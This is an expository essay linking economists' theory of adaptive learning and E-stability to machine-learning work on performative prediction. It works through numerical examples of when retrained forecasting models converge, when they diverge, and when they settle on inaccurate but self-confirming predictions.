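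Real people don't give data from the 1950s as much weight as last year's. Forecasters with a constant gain give recent data more weight, and their gap from the self-confirming forecast shrinks by a fixed percentage each period, which is much faster in the long run than with equal weights. The table compares the two kinds of forecaster, using a constant gain of 0.05, which is at the top of the range common in macroeconomic models. The last column gives the constant-gain forecasters' typical distance from the self-confirming forecast after they have stopped getting closer, when the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

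| b | Equal weights: data needed to cut the gap tenfold | Gain of 0.05: observations needed | Gain of 0.05: lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times as much | 45 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 91 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 316 times | 114 | 0.25 |
| 0.84 | 1.8 million times | 287 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 10^20 times | 920 | 0.71 |

With forgetting, learning no longer takes an astronomically long time. At b = 0.84, people with this gain would close two thirds of the gap in about 34 years. That is still a long time for a theory of business cycles, and their forecasts never settle.

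### Gradient learners and mixed crowds

Stochastic-gradient learning is recursive least squares without the division by R, the running average of the squared predictors. People who forecast a price from a cost x simply add

gain × x × (price − θx)

to θ each period. This moves θ a little way in the direction that would have reduced the latest squared error. It needs less computation than least squares, and in an ordinary statistical problem it finds the right answer too, only less efficiently.

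In a self-referential system it may not find the answer at all. The economist Chryssi Giannitsarou gave an example in 2005, in a model where the outcome depends partly on its own past values. The equilibrium is E-stable, so least-squares learners reach it, and gradient learners do not. Evans, Honkapohja and Williams (2005), in *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning*, worked out when this happens. For gradient learners the differential equation becomes

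dθ/dτ = M × (T(θ) − θ)

where M is the matrix of average squares and products of the predictors. With a single predictor, M is a positive number, which changes the speed and nothing else. With several, it can change the direction.

Least squares can converge where gradient learning does not. In the smallest example Evans and colleagues found, people forecast from two strongly correlated variables, and today's outcome falls by 1.88 when the forecast of tomorrow's outcome rises by one. The T-map's slope in the first coefficient alone is about 1.77, so that coefficient would diverge if the second did not correct it. Under least squares, the second coefficient corrects it fast enough for the pair to spiral in to the equilibrium. Gradient learners cannot tell which variable caused an error, so they adjust both coefficients, the correction comes at the wrong time, and the pair slowly spirals out.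 The reverse happens in another example, where gradient learners converge on an equilibrium that is not E-stable.

Evans and colleagues found both examples through a random computer search of models with large negative effects, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. In the New Keynesian model with realistic parameters and independent shocks, the two methods converge under the same condition. The failure also depends on units. Restating a cost in cents instead of euros makes x 100 times as large and the effect of one revision on the forecast 10,000 times as large, whereas least squares gives the same forecasts in either unit. If people first transform their predictors to be uncorrelated and equally variable, M becomes the identity matrix and E-stability again determines whether learning converges.

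Evans and colleagues prove that gradient learning with a constant gain is the best rule for a forecaster who distrusts the model and wants to limit the worst-case damage. In their simulations without feedback, it clearly beat least squares when the true coefficients changed suddenly and the gain was low.

Forecasts can also fail to converge when people learn at different speeds. Suppose two groups forecast the same price. A rise of 1 in the first group's forecast raises the price by 1.5, and a rise of 1 in the second group's forecast lowers it by 1. Overall b is 0.5, and the forecasts converge if both groups learn at the same speed. But if the first group revises more than four times as fast as the second, the forecasts diverge, because the group that amplifies errors acts before the group that dampens them. This cannot happen when each group's own effect is below 1 and the two effects add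 up to less than 1. For larger systems, Honkapohja and Mitra showed in 2005 that different learning speeds do not prevent convergence if the matrix of the T-map's derivative minus the identity stays stable after multiplication by any positive definite matrix, which is a much stronger condition than E-stability.

### Rules that fit their own data and are still wrong

So far the learners have at least been estimating the right equation. Suppose instead that a price depends on fertiliser cost x, on rainfall z and on the forecast itself:

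price = x + z + 0.6 × forecast + noise

Farmers look only at cost, x, and forecast θx. Rainfall tends to be 0.5 higher when cost is 1 higher, so in a regression on cost alone, the coefficient on cost includes part of the effect of rainfall. The T-map is T(θ) = 1.5 + 0.6θ, and the farmers converge to θ = 3.75. With both variables in the regression, they would have converged to a coefficient of 2.5 on each.

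Economists call the first outcome a restricted-perceptions equilibrium. The forecasters use a rule of limited form, and no other rule of that form fits the data better. Someone who also measured rainfall could forecast better than the farmers, but the farmers only check whether their errors are correlated with cost. They find no correlation, so they see no reason to change their rule.

The convergence condition has not changed, since b is still 0.6. Only the destination has.

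*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) generalised the idea to people who choose actions as well as forecasts. Each person has a set of models they consider possible, and the truth may lie outside that set. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, everyone acts optimally given their beliefs and believes only in the models in their set that are closest to the true distribution of outcomes. The closest models are those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much lower the log-probability of the data is, on average, under the model than under the true distribution. People's actions affect the true distribution, so their beliefs and actions must be consistent with each other.

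One of their examples is a worker who pays a progressive income tax but thinks the rate is flat. In this illustration, income z is measured in tens of thousands of euros, the tax is z²/4, and the effort of earning z is equivalent to losing another z²/4. The worker's best income is 1, which leaves a surplus of 0.5 after tax and effort. A worker who believes in a flat rate r instead earns 2(1 − r) and pays an average tax of (1 − r)/2 per euro. The T-map is therefore T(r) = 0.5 − 0.5r, and learning converges to a rate of one third. The worker then earns 1.33 and pays exactly one third of it in tax, but the surplus is only 0.44. The last euro is taxed at two thirds, which the worker would discover only by trying a different income and dropping the idea of a flat rate.

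Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it converges. Exact optimisers cannot reach some of these equilibria, but people who are short-sighted and make small mistakes that disappear over time can reach any of them.

Thomas Sargent's best-known case, which Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, analyse, has a government as the learner. Unemployment averages 5 percent, and it falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected. The public understands policy and expects whatever inflation the government aims for. The government leaves expectations out of its regression and believes in a fixed trade-off:

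unemployment = intercept − inflation

The policymaker wants to keep the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation low, so it aims for inflation equal to half the intercept it believes in. If it aims for x, the public expects x, only accidental deviations from x affect unemployment, and the regression gives an intercept of 5 + x. The T-map, which takes the believed intercept to the estimated one, is therefore 5 + 0.5 × intercept. Applying it repeatedly leads to an intercept of 10 and inflation of 5 percent. Average unemployment would be the same with zero inflation.

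The government is right about small surprises, since an extra point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by a point. It is wrong about what would happen if it aimed for zero inflation, and it collects no data on that as long as it keeps aiming for 5%. Cho and colleagues call this an "experimentation trap".

### Escapes

A government that weights all its data equally stays in the trap. In simulations published in 1999, Sargent found that a government with a constant gain, which gives recent data more weight, escapes repeatedly. Inflation stays near 5, drops quickly to about zero, climbs slowly back, and drops again, although nothing in the economy has changed.

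The fall from 5 percent inflation starts by chance. When inflation is near 5 percent, it hardly varies, so the government estimates the trade-off between inflation and unemployment from small accidental changes. Suppose that for several periods inflation happens to come in above target while an unrelated shock keeps unemployment from falling. The estimated trade-off weakens, and the government aims for slightly lower inflation. The public expects the cut, so unemployment stays at 5 percent, and the data now contain a deliberate change in inflation with no change in unemployment. This weakens the estimate further, and the cuts continue until inflation is near zero, where the government believes, almost correctly, that it cannot lower unemployment by raising inflation.

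The government then forgets what it learned, because the old data lose their weight in its estimates. With inflation steady at zero, the only variation left is again accidental. That variation shows a short-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and the government goes back to exploiting it.

Cho and colleagues describe this with two differential equations. One gives the average movement of beliefs, which leads to 5 percent inflation from any starting point. The other adds the most likely run of shocks that can push beliefs away from there, and it leads to zero inflation. They prove that as the gain shrinks, escapes become exponentially rare and nearly all follow the same path.

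"Rare" turns out to apply only to extremely small gains. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* simulates a simple version of the model 400 times for each gain. With a gain of 0.02 the first escape comes after 77 periods on average, with 0.005 after about 400, and every one of them heads towards low inflation. In a run of 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02, target inflation is above 4 percent only a tenth of the time and averages 2.5. The model has one equilibrium, it is E-stable, and it is a poor description of what usually happens. Governments that add past inflation and unemployment to their regression escape sooner still. (The rate that Cho and colleagues calculated for that richer model relied on a theorem that Williams later found had been misapplied, but the simulations agree with the comparison.)

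QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* points out that the model's drops in inflation look like the one in the United States after Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in 1979. The resemblance suggests that the model may explain that history but doesn't establish it, because inflation would have followed the same path if Volcker had learned from the right economists instead.

Escapes can also occur in models without a government. *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (2018) studies a monopolist that is learning its demand curve and has a single equilibrium. When shocks to its costs and to demand are correlated, its beliefs repeatedly leave that equilibrium. A smaller gain makes these escapes less frequent but leaves their size about the same.

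Whether instability is bad depends on what the learner is escaping from. Evans and colleagues also ran the inflation model with plain gradient learners, which never escaped. These learners did better by statistical standards, but they left inflation near 5 percent. The less stable least-squares government had inflation near zero much of the time and lower losses overall. When the economy's true coefficients drifted, the ranking reversed for gains above about 0.03, because least squares then sent inflation far above 5 percent or well below zero.

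### Learning to believe in sunspots

Michael Woodford showed in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990) that learning can even lead people to a sunspot equilibrium, in which they forecast from an irrelevant signal.

In a market where today's price falls by 2 when the price people expect tomorrow rises by 1, b is −2 for people who forecast only an average, so their forecasts converge. Suppose they add a dummy variable for sunspots, which are either present or absent and switch nine days out of ten. If early prices happened to be slightly higher on sunspot days, people may come to believe that prices are θ above average on those days and θ below average on the others. On a sunspot day they expect that tomorrow will probably be spotless, so they expect a price 0.8θ below average, which raises today's price by 1.6θ. Because this is more than the θ they believed in, they raise their estimate,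 and the effect grows.

The slope for the sunspot coefficient is −2 × −0.8 = 1.6. Because this is above 1, the equilibrium that people could learn without sunspots in their regression is unstable when they include them. If the response were linear, the effect would grow without limit. In Woodford's overlapping-generations model, the response weakens as the swings get bigger, so people settle on a definite and accurate belief that sunspots matter, even though the economy also has an equilibrium in which they don't.

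The signal does this damage only if people consider it, it is the right kind of signal, and the market responds strongly to expectations. A signal that changed state on half of all days would have no effect here, because it would not help people predict tomorrow. If the market's response were −0.5, no switching pattern could bring the slope above 0.5, and people running the same regression would learn to ignore sunspots. In other models with many equilibria, learners do not find the sunspot equilibria. Still, E-stability always depends on which variables people consider, and adding variables can make a stable equilibrium unstable.

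### Economies too complex or too changeable to learn

In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Benjamin Moll criticizes the equilibrium that learning is supposed to reach. In models where households differ, interest rates depend on how income and wealth are distributed across the population. A household with rational expectations that is considering a mortgage would have to forecast that entire distribution to forecast its interest payments. Economists struggle to solve the resulting equation, which they call the "Monster equation", even with their best computers, and Moll finds it implausible that home buyers solve it.

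Moll argues against assuming rational expectations and lists least-squares learning among the promising replacements. He wants people in models to forecast prices directly, in a way that economists can compute, that fits the evidence on what people actually expect, and that responds when policy changes. But a household that predicts interest rates from past interest rates omits the distribution of wealth from its regression, so if its forecasts converge, they will in general converge to a restricted-perceptions equilibrium. Moll's argument therefore doesn't change the mathematics of convergence, but it implies that learning is unlikely to reach the rational expectations equilibrium.

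Physicists who work on economics go further and doubt that there is much convergence. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, asks whether it happens "on time scales that matter" when technology, institutions and policies keep changing. The T-map gives a rough answer. Suppose the self-confirming forecast rises by a small amount d every period. Learners with a gain of 0.05 end up trailing it by 20d if there is no feedback (b = 0), by 50d if b is 0.6 and by 400d if b is 0.95. Learners who weight all data equally keep falling further behind. At b = 0.6, their forecast moves less than a third as far as the self-confirming one, however long they keep learning.

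Bouchaud gives three ways in which large systems miss equilibrium. First, they can get stuck in one of many possible states. His example is a restaurant that people like better when it is full, which may be packed or nearly empty at the same price, depending on its past. Second, they can cycle or behave chaotically without ever settling, which he considers normal when many units influence each other unequally. This is plausible, since a single eigenvalue with real part above 1 among thousands is enough to prevent learning. Third, they can drift towards the edge of instability and stay there. Close to that edge, shocks have large effects that take very long to fade, just as the lasting error and the waiting time in the table above both grow as b approaches 1.

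He acknowledges that these are scenarios and that there is no "smoking gun" in the data, but he wants the burden of proof to fall on those who assume equilibrium. That seems too convenient, because his toy models show that an economy could behave this way, while Muth's market, where b is negative, shows that one could also settle quickly. The important question is how close b is to 1 in actual economies. The calculations by Christiano and colleagues are harder for defenders of equilibrium to dismiss than anything in the physics, because their figure of 0.84 comes from the mainstream's own model with ordinary parameter values.

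## Convergence theorems for retrained machine-learning models

Economists who study learning usually write down an equation for how forecasts affect prices, but a bank that retrains a credit model has no such equation for how applicants react to it. The model has many parameters, and applicants may respond by changing their spending, their application forms or both. In the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues therefore made only one assumption about the reaction, which was a limit on how much the data can change when the model changes. From this they derived a condition under which last-batch retraining converges.

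### How far the data can move

The distribution map D has no memory: a model with parameters θ always produces the same distribution of data, D(θ), whichever models came before it. To compare two distributions, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and φ,

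distance between D(θ) and D(φ) ≤ ε × distance between θ and φ

In the simulated credit market, applicants want the model to predict a low risk of default, and with some effort they can change some of their features, such as the number of credit lines they hold. Each applicant does best by shifting those features by ε times the weights the model puts on them, and ε is larger when the features are easier to change. On the straight line T(θ) = a + bθ, raising the forecast by one shifts every outcome by b, so ε = |b|.

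The theorem also depends on two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The curvature γ measures how quickly the loss steepens as the parameters move away from the best fit. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If εβ/γ is below 1, last-batch retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.6, five rounds remove at least 92 percent of the distance.

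Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the cleanest form of the proof, which follows two models through one round of retraining. If models θ and φ are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so at any point the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. At the model that best fits φ's data, the slope on φ's data is zero, so the slope on θ's data is at most βεd. But the curvature makes that slope at least γ times the distance to the model that best fits θ's data. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining makes them all converge to the same model.

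For squared error, β/γ is 1, so on the straight line the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. This is the economists' condition for a gain of 1, and it is stricter than E-stability, which sets no lower limit on b.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the loss is y × θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ. If θ starts above zero, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. After the model is retrained to −1, the outcome becomes −ε and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. The model keeps switching between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback is.

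Perdomo and colleagues suggest penalising large parameters to add curvature to losses that have too little. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that the penalty may destroy the equilibrium one wanted to find. For example, the straight line with a = 1 and b = 1.2 has only one self-confirming forecast, −5, and retraining moves away from it. If the company adds a penalty of θ²/4 to half the squared error, each new forecast is two thirds of the last outcome. The forecasts then converge to 3.33, which is not self-confirming because the outcome there is 5.

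Other researchers have loosened the conditions. Two neural networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide to how people will react. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the network's predictions instead. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds converges on a broader class of problems, and can converge faster than is possible when retraining on only the last batch. In the straight-line example, retraining on the last batch converges when b is between −1 and 1, and averaging the last two batches extends that range to between −2 and 1.

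The theorem assumes that the company sees the whole distribution at every round. If it sees only samples, the original guarantee needs a number of data points that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later result that avoids this requirement, in which a company can update and redeploy after every observation and still converge if εβ/γ is below 1 and its steps shrink at the right rate. If deployments are expensive, the company can collect more data between them, which reduces the number of deployments but increases the total data it needs.

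### A cut-off that defeats retraining

A finite ε rules out jumps in the outcome as the forecast changes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Raising the forecast from 0.5 by any amount, however small, changes the outcome by 1, so no finite ε is large enough.

A model that forecasts 0 produces the outcome 1. The next model, trained on that outcome, forecasts 1 and produces 0, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. No stable model exists because no forecast equals the outcome it causes, as with the doctors who treat every patient above a certain risk. The lowest squared error a single model can achieve is 1/4, by forecasting 1/2. The outcome is then 1, so retraining would replace this model with one that forecasts 1.

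### Why the most accurate model exaggerates

Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the most accurate model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model's forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + x(μ + εθ). The T-map is T(θ) = μ + εθ, so μ is the stable signal a and ε is the feedback slope b.

Suppose "heads" means recovery from an illness, x is 1 for younger patients and −1 for older ones, and patients who hear a hopeful forecast recover more often. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) mentions this placebo effect as a case of positive feedback. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. If every patient hears "50 percent", 60 percent of the younger patients and 40 percent of the older ones recover.

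The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25, and it gives the lowest squared error after accounting for the model's effect on outcomes. The table also includes the model trained on patients who all heard "50 percent".

| Model | Younger patients: forecast, recovered | Older patients: forecast, recovered | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without feedback, θ = 0.1 | 60%, 63% | 40%, 37% | 0.234 |
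| Stable, θ = 0.143 | 64.3%, 64.3% | 35.7%, 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 75%, 67.5% | 25%, 32.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right, while the optimal model exaggerates in both directions and still has the lower error. Tsoy and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected squared error in two. If the true probability is p,

expected squared error = (forecast − p)² + p(1 − p)

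The second term is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, which is largest at p = 1/2. Without feedback, no forecaster can reduce it. With positive feedback, a bolder forecast pushes p away from 1/2 and makes the outcome easier to predict. Starting from the stable model, a small exaggeration lowers the uncertainty in proportion to its size but raises the first term only in proportion to its square, so some exaggeration always reduces the sum of the two terms.

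The optimal model, which is optimal only in its accuracy score, is worse for the older patients. Under it, 32.5 percent of them recover, compared with 35.7 percent under the stable model.

Under negative feedback, the most accurate model makes forecasts that are too close to 50%. With ε = −0.3, the optimal θ is 0.0625, lower than the stable θ of 0.077, because a more extreme forecast would push the outcome's probability towards 50% and make the outcome harder to predict.

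Retraining cannot find the optimal model. On the data that the stable model produces, a model with θ = 0.25 has an error of 0.241, worse than the stable model's 0.230, and it shows its advantage only after it is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the current data better) from steering (moving the data to where they are easier to fit). They compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can check stability with the data in hand, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

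When feedback is weak, a stable model is close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ. With ε = 0.03, the two values of θ in the example are 0.103 and 0.106.

When feedback is strong, retraining can converge to the least accurate model. Suppose μ is 0 and ε is 0.6, so that age affects recovery only through the forecasts. Retraining then converges to a forecast of 50 percent for everybody, with a squared error of 0.25, and every other model has a lower error. If a model instead forecast a 100 percent chance of recovery for the young and 0 percent for the old, 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old would recover. Its error would be only 0.2, but I would not want a hospital to use it.

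A company that wanted the optimum would have to experiment. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method that gives two slightly different models to two halves of the population, compares their errors and moves towards the better one. The method's guarantees require the error to be a bowl-shaped function of the deployed model. In the coin example, this holds only when ε is below 1/2, although retraining converges for ε up to 1.

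The incentive to exaggerate also depends on timing. Tsoy and colleagues consider forecasts that change faster than people can respond to them, as with road congestion. A forecaster who cares only about the next score then has no reason to exaggerate, because people have not yet reacted when that score comes in, but one who also cares about the following score does.

### Strong feedback and the search for one stable model

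If the parameters are bounded, the loss is convex, and the data distribution changes continuously with the parameters, a stable model exists however strong the feedback is. Retraining on only the latest batch may fail to converge to it once εβ/γ reaches 1, but a more sophisticated method might find it.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete when the ratio is just above 1, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody has found a fast general way to compute it, and a fast method for one complete problem would solve them all. The best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The ratio at which finding a stable model becomes hard depends on how exact the answer has to be. With a tolerance of 0.001, the problem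 is already hard at a ratio of about 1.07. If the ratio exceeds 1 by far less than the tolerance, a fast method does exist.

The hardness holds even for squared error and a linear response in many dimensions. Without bounds on the parameters, anyone who knows the coefficients of a linear map can solve for its fixed point. In the hard cases, each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, so one also has to work out which parameters end up at a limit, and the answer for each depends on the others.

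Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, for responses in general, a company that learns about the population only by deploying models and retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This lower bound does not depend on unproved assumptions about computation.

These are worst cases. A company with a single bounded forecast can find a stable value by bisection, which halves the range with each deployment, so ten deployments narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. On the line with b = −1.5, where the ratio is 1.5, forecasters who average all past data also converge easily. The ratio measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction, so it does not distinguish this easy case from the hard ones.

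Strong feedback can also make it impossible to say how uncertain a forecast is. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies methods that give a set of possible outcomes guaranteed to contain the true one, for example, 90 percent of the time. It measures sensitivity by how much the probability of any event can change, and proves that at a sensitivity of 1 or more, no finite amount of data can guarantee such coverage at the stable model unless the set contains every outcome.

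The proof compares two worlds. In the first, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast, up to a limit of 99 percent. In the second, it is one point less likely, down to a limit of 1 percent. The stable forecast is therefore 99 percent in the first world and 1 percent in the second. Yet a forecast of 50 percent leads to a probability of 51 percent in the first and 49 percent in the second, and a modest sample cannot tell these apart. A larger sample can, but a gap smaller than one point would make the two worlds indistinguishable again. The guarantee is possible when the sensitivity is below 1, but the data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − sensitivity)², which is 4 at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 100 at 0.9.

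### Mixtures of past models

Randomising between models, which produced correct average forecasts for the doctors' patients, also avoids the hardness. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the company pick at random, with equal probability, among the models it has used so far. They call this mixture stable if, as before, no single model would have done better on the mixture's data.

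Their argument uses regret, a concept from online learning, which studies forecasters who receive data one round at a time. Regret is the total loss of the models a forecaster used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round goes to zero whatever data arrive, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent, and usually a much milder one.

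Let z_t be the data that appear while model θ_t is in use. For any alternative model θ′,

average over rounds of [loss(θ_t, z_t) − loss(θ′, z_t)] ≤ regret / number of rounds

The left side compares the company's models with θ′ on the data those models produced. The definition of a stable mixture uses the same comparison, but over the whole distribution instead of the sample z_t. The company chooses each model before it sees that round's data, so the sampling errors average zero. The mixture is therefore stable up to an error no larger than the regret per round, and the proof does not depend on how people respond.

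Many standard methods are no-regret algorithms. Pooled retraining is one if the loss has enough curvature, and its error then shrinks roughly like 1/T after T rounds. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is one for any convex loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. Last-batch retraining has no such guarantee.

The threshold example shows the difference. Last-batch retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a squared error of 1 every time, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had 0.25 on the same data. Its regret stays at 0.75 per round for ever. Pooled retraining, starting from 0, forecasts

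0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Its regret per round is 0.30 after six rounds, 0.025 after a hundred and 0.003 after a thousand.

In the long run, half the models in this mixture forecast exactly 1/2 and the others forecast slightly more. Half the outcomes are 1, so the forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong by about a half. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is exactly 1/2 and 0 if it is any higher, so anyone who could see which model was in use would know the outcome for certain. The company has no reason to retrain, because no single model would have done better on these data, yet it still cannot tell one case from another. The mixture is also optimal in this example, since no model's error can be below 1/4, so the error is not due to a flaw in the algorithm.

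Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. I think this claims too much. The theorem requires a bounded loss, and the regret guarantees they use for retraining and gradient descent require bounded parameters. On the line with a = 1 and b = 1.2, pooled forecasts grow without limit. If the company allows only forecasts from 0 to 10, the forecasts reach 10 after about 160 rounds and stay there, while the outcome stays at 13. This counts as stable because no permitted forecast fits better, even though only the company's cap stops the forecasts from growing further.

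Comparing a mixture only with fixed models also makes the test easy to pass when feedback is positive. On the same line, suppose a forecaster picks 0 or 10 with equal probability. The outcomes are 1 and 13, and the average squared error is 5. The best constant forecast for those outcomes is 7, with an error of 36. The mixture is stable, although both of its forecasts are wrong, because its forecasts track swings that they cause.

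These objections matter less when feedback is mild. In their companion paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo show that one can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model under the older conditions (a well-behaved loss and a population that responds similarly to similar predictions). Mixtures then lose nothing compared with the original definition, and they provide another way to compute the model that satisfies it.

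### Several predictors, memory and outside drift

Drivers in most cities use more than one navigation app. Suppose that raising any one app's forecast of congestion on a road by one unit lowers the actual congestion by 0.3. An app alone in the market could safely retrain on its last batch, but if ten such apps retrain at the same time, the total slope is −3 and their forecasts swing ever more widely. Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that simultaneous retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squared εβ/γ ratios, one for each company, is below 1. In this example the condition holds for up to three apps, which is also the largest number that can retrain together and still converge.

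Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several forecasters of a single outcome. Under some conditions, the forecasters converge to a stable and optimal result from any starting point. If their updates are too large, their forecasts can become mathematically chaotic. Farina and Perdomo's argument applies to this setting almost unchanged. If every forecaster uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint history of all their models is a stable mixture, however many forecasters there are. No forecaster could have done better on the data it saw by using one fixed model. Their forecasts may still never settle down, because a history of swinging forecasts can also form a stable mixture.

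The basic framework leaves out people's memory of earlier rounds, although a listener's taste in music, for example, reflects years of recommendations. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the original convergence results to populations with memory. In the paper's setup, each round's distribution is a weighted average of the previous round's distribution and the one that the current model would eventually produce.

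On the straight line, memory has the same effect as a smaller gain. If the current model has a weight of one half and the company retrains on the last batch, then

new θ = θ + 0.5 × (T(θ) − θ)

This is the economists' revision rule with a constant gain of one half, except that the population adjusts slowly instead of the company. With b = −1.5, last-batch retraining diverges if people react at once but converges if they react this slowly. If b is above 1, it diverges even when people react slowly.

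Farina and Perdomo also extend their result to populations with any kind of memory, but it is less informative there. The result compares the models a company used with a fixed alternative on the data that actually appeared. If the company had used the alternative from the start, people would have had a different history, and the data might have been very different.

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic treat each round's data as a mix of one part that reacts to the model and an outside part that does not. The outside part weakens the feedback. If it makes up half the data, b halves, so a system with b = 1.2, which retraining could not stabilise, instead has a slope of 0.6 and converges.

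But the outside data can also change. With a = 1, b = 1.2 and half the data from outside, the self-confirming forecast is 1.25 when the outside average is 0 and 3.75 when it is 2. If the average switches between the two every round, retraining on the last batch always moves the model toward the previous round's self-confirming forecast instead of the current one. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from last-batch retraining, compared with using each round's stable model, is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves.

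They tested this in a credit-scoring simulation based on records of 30,000 people, in which some applicants changed their features to improve their scores and others did not. When the unresponsive applicants' features changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share shrank. When their features stayed the same, retraining did worse the faster the share shrank, and it did best when nobody responded to the model.

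## What E-stability says about how AI models are retrained

Suppose a traffic app's forecasts have a feedback slope of −1.5. The 2020 theorem on retraining does not guarantee that the forecasts will settle, but according to the E-stability test they will. The theorem applies if the company retrains its model on the last batch alone, while E-stability applies if it revises the forecasts in small steps.

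### One map, two vocabularies

Few authors have connected the two bodies of theory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the 2020 theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of the 1954 argument that correct public forecasts exist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* connects the theories more closely by comparing an AI agent that learns a model of its surroundings while acting on that model to a least-squares forecaster. If the agent's model can represent the truth, E-stability determines whether learning converges. Hardt's paper on stable signals contains the results closest to the economists' but cites none of their work on learning.

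The matches in this table follow from the definitions, not from a published theorem.

| Economics | Machine learning | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| T-map | Retraining map, from the deployed model to the best fit to its data | Same definition |
| Rational expectations equilibrium | Performatively stable model | Same if the model can fit the truth |
| Gain of 1 | Last-batch retraining | Same update |
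| Gain of 1/t | Pooled retraining | Same update for an average, with equal batches |
| Small constant gain | A few small gradient steps per deployment | Same with one parameter, but can differ with several |
| Projection facility | Fixed limits on the parameters | Similar purpose |

### Why the training schedule matters

The 2020 theorem's measure of feedback, ε, has no sign, so the theorem treats a slope of −1.5 like a slope of 1.5. That is reasonable for last-batch retraining, since the forecasts diverge in both cases. But it is too strict for smaller revisions, which overshoot less and, if small enough, converge at a slope of −1.5.

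Hardt proves a version of each condition. In the paper's model, the company may add a penalty of δ × forecast² to the squared error. If it retrains fully on the last batch, its forecasts converge only if the absolute value of b is below 1 + δ. If it takes one small gradient step per deployment, they converge only if b is below 1 + δ, with no lower limit. Without a penalty (δ = 0), the first condition is the economists' condition for a gain of 1, and the second is their condition for E-stability.

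Like the economists' theorem, the gradient result requires steps that shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1/t meet both requirements. For constant steps, Hardt gives a bound on the error that remains. For a single average with b = 0.6, a step of 0.05 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 0.25, the same as for the economists' constant-gain forecasters.

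Companies usually take many gradient steps between deployments. Suppose that each step closes a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the average outcome in the latest batch. After k steps on that batch, the model has closed a fraction 1 − 0.9^k of the gap, which is its gain. With b = −1.5, the forecasts converge only if the gain is below 0.8. Fifteen steps per deployment give a gain of 0.794, which is low enough, but sixteen give 0.815, and the forecasts swing more and more widely. Training longer on each batch improves the fit to that batch, but under strong negative feedback it can make the forecasts unstable.

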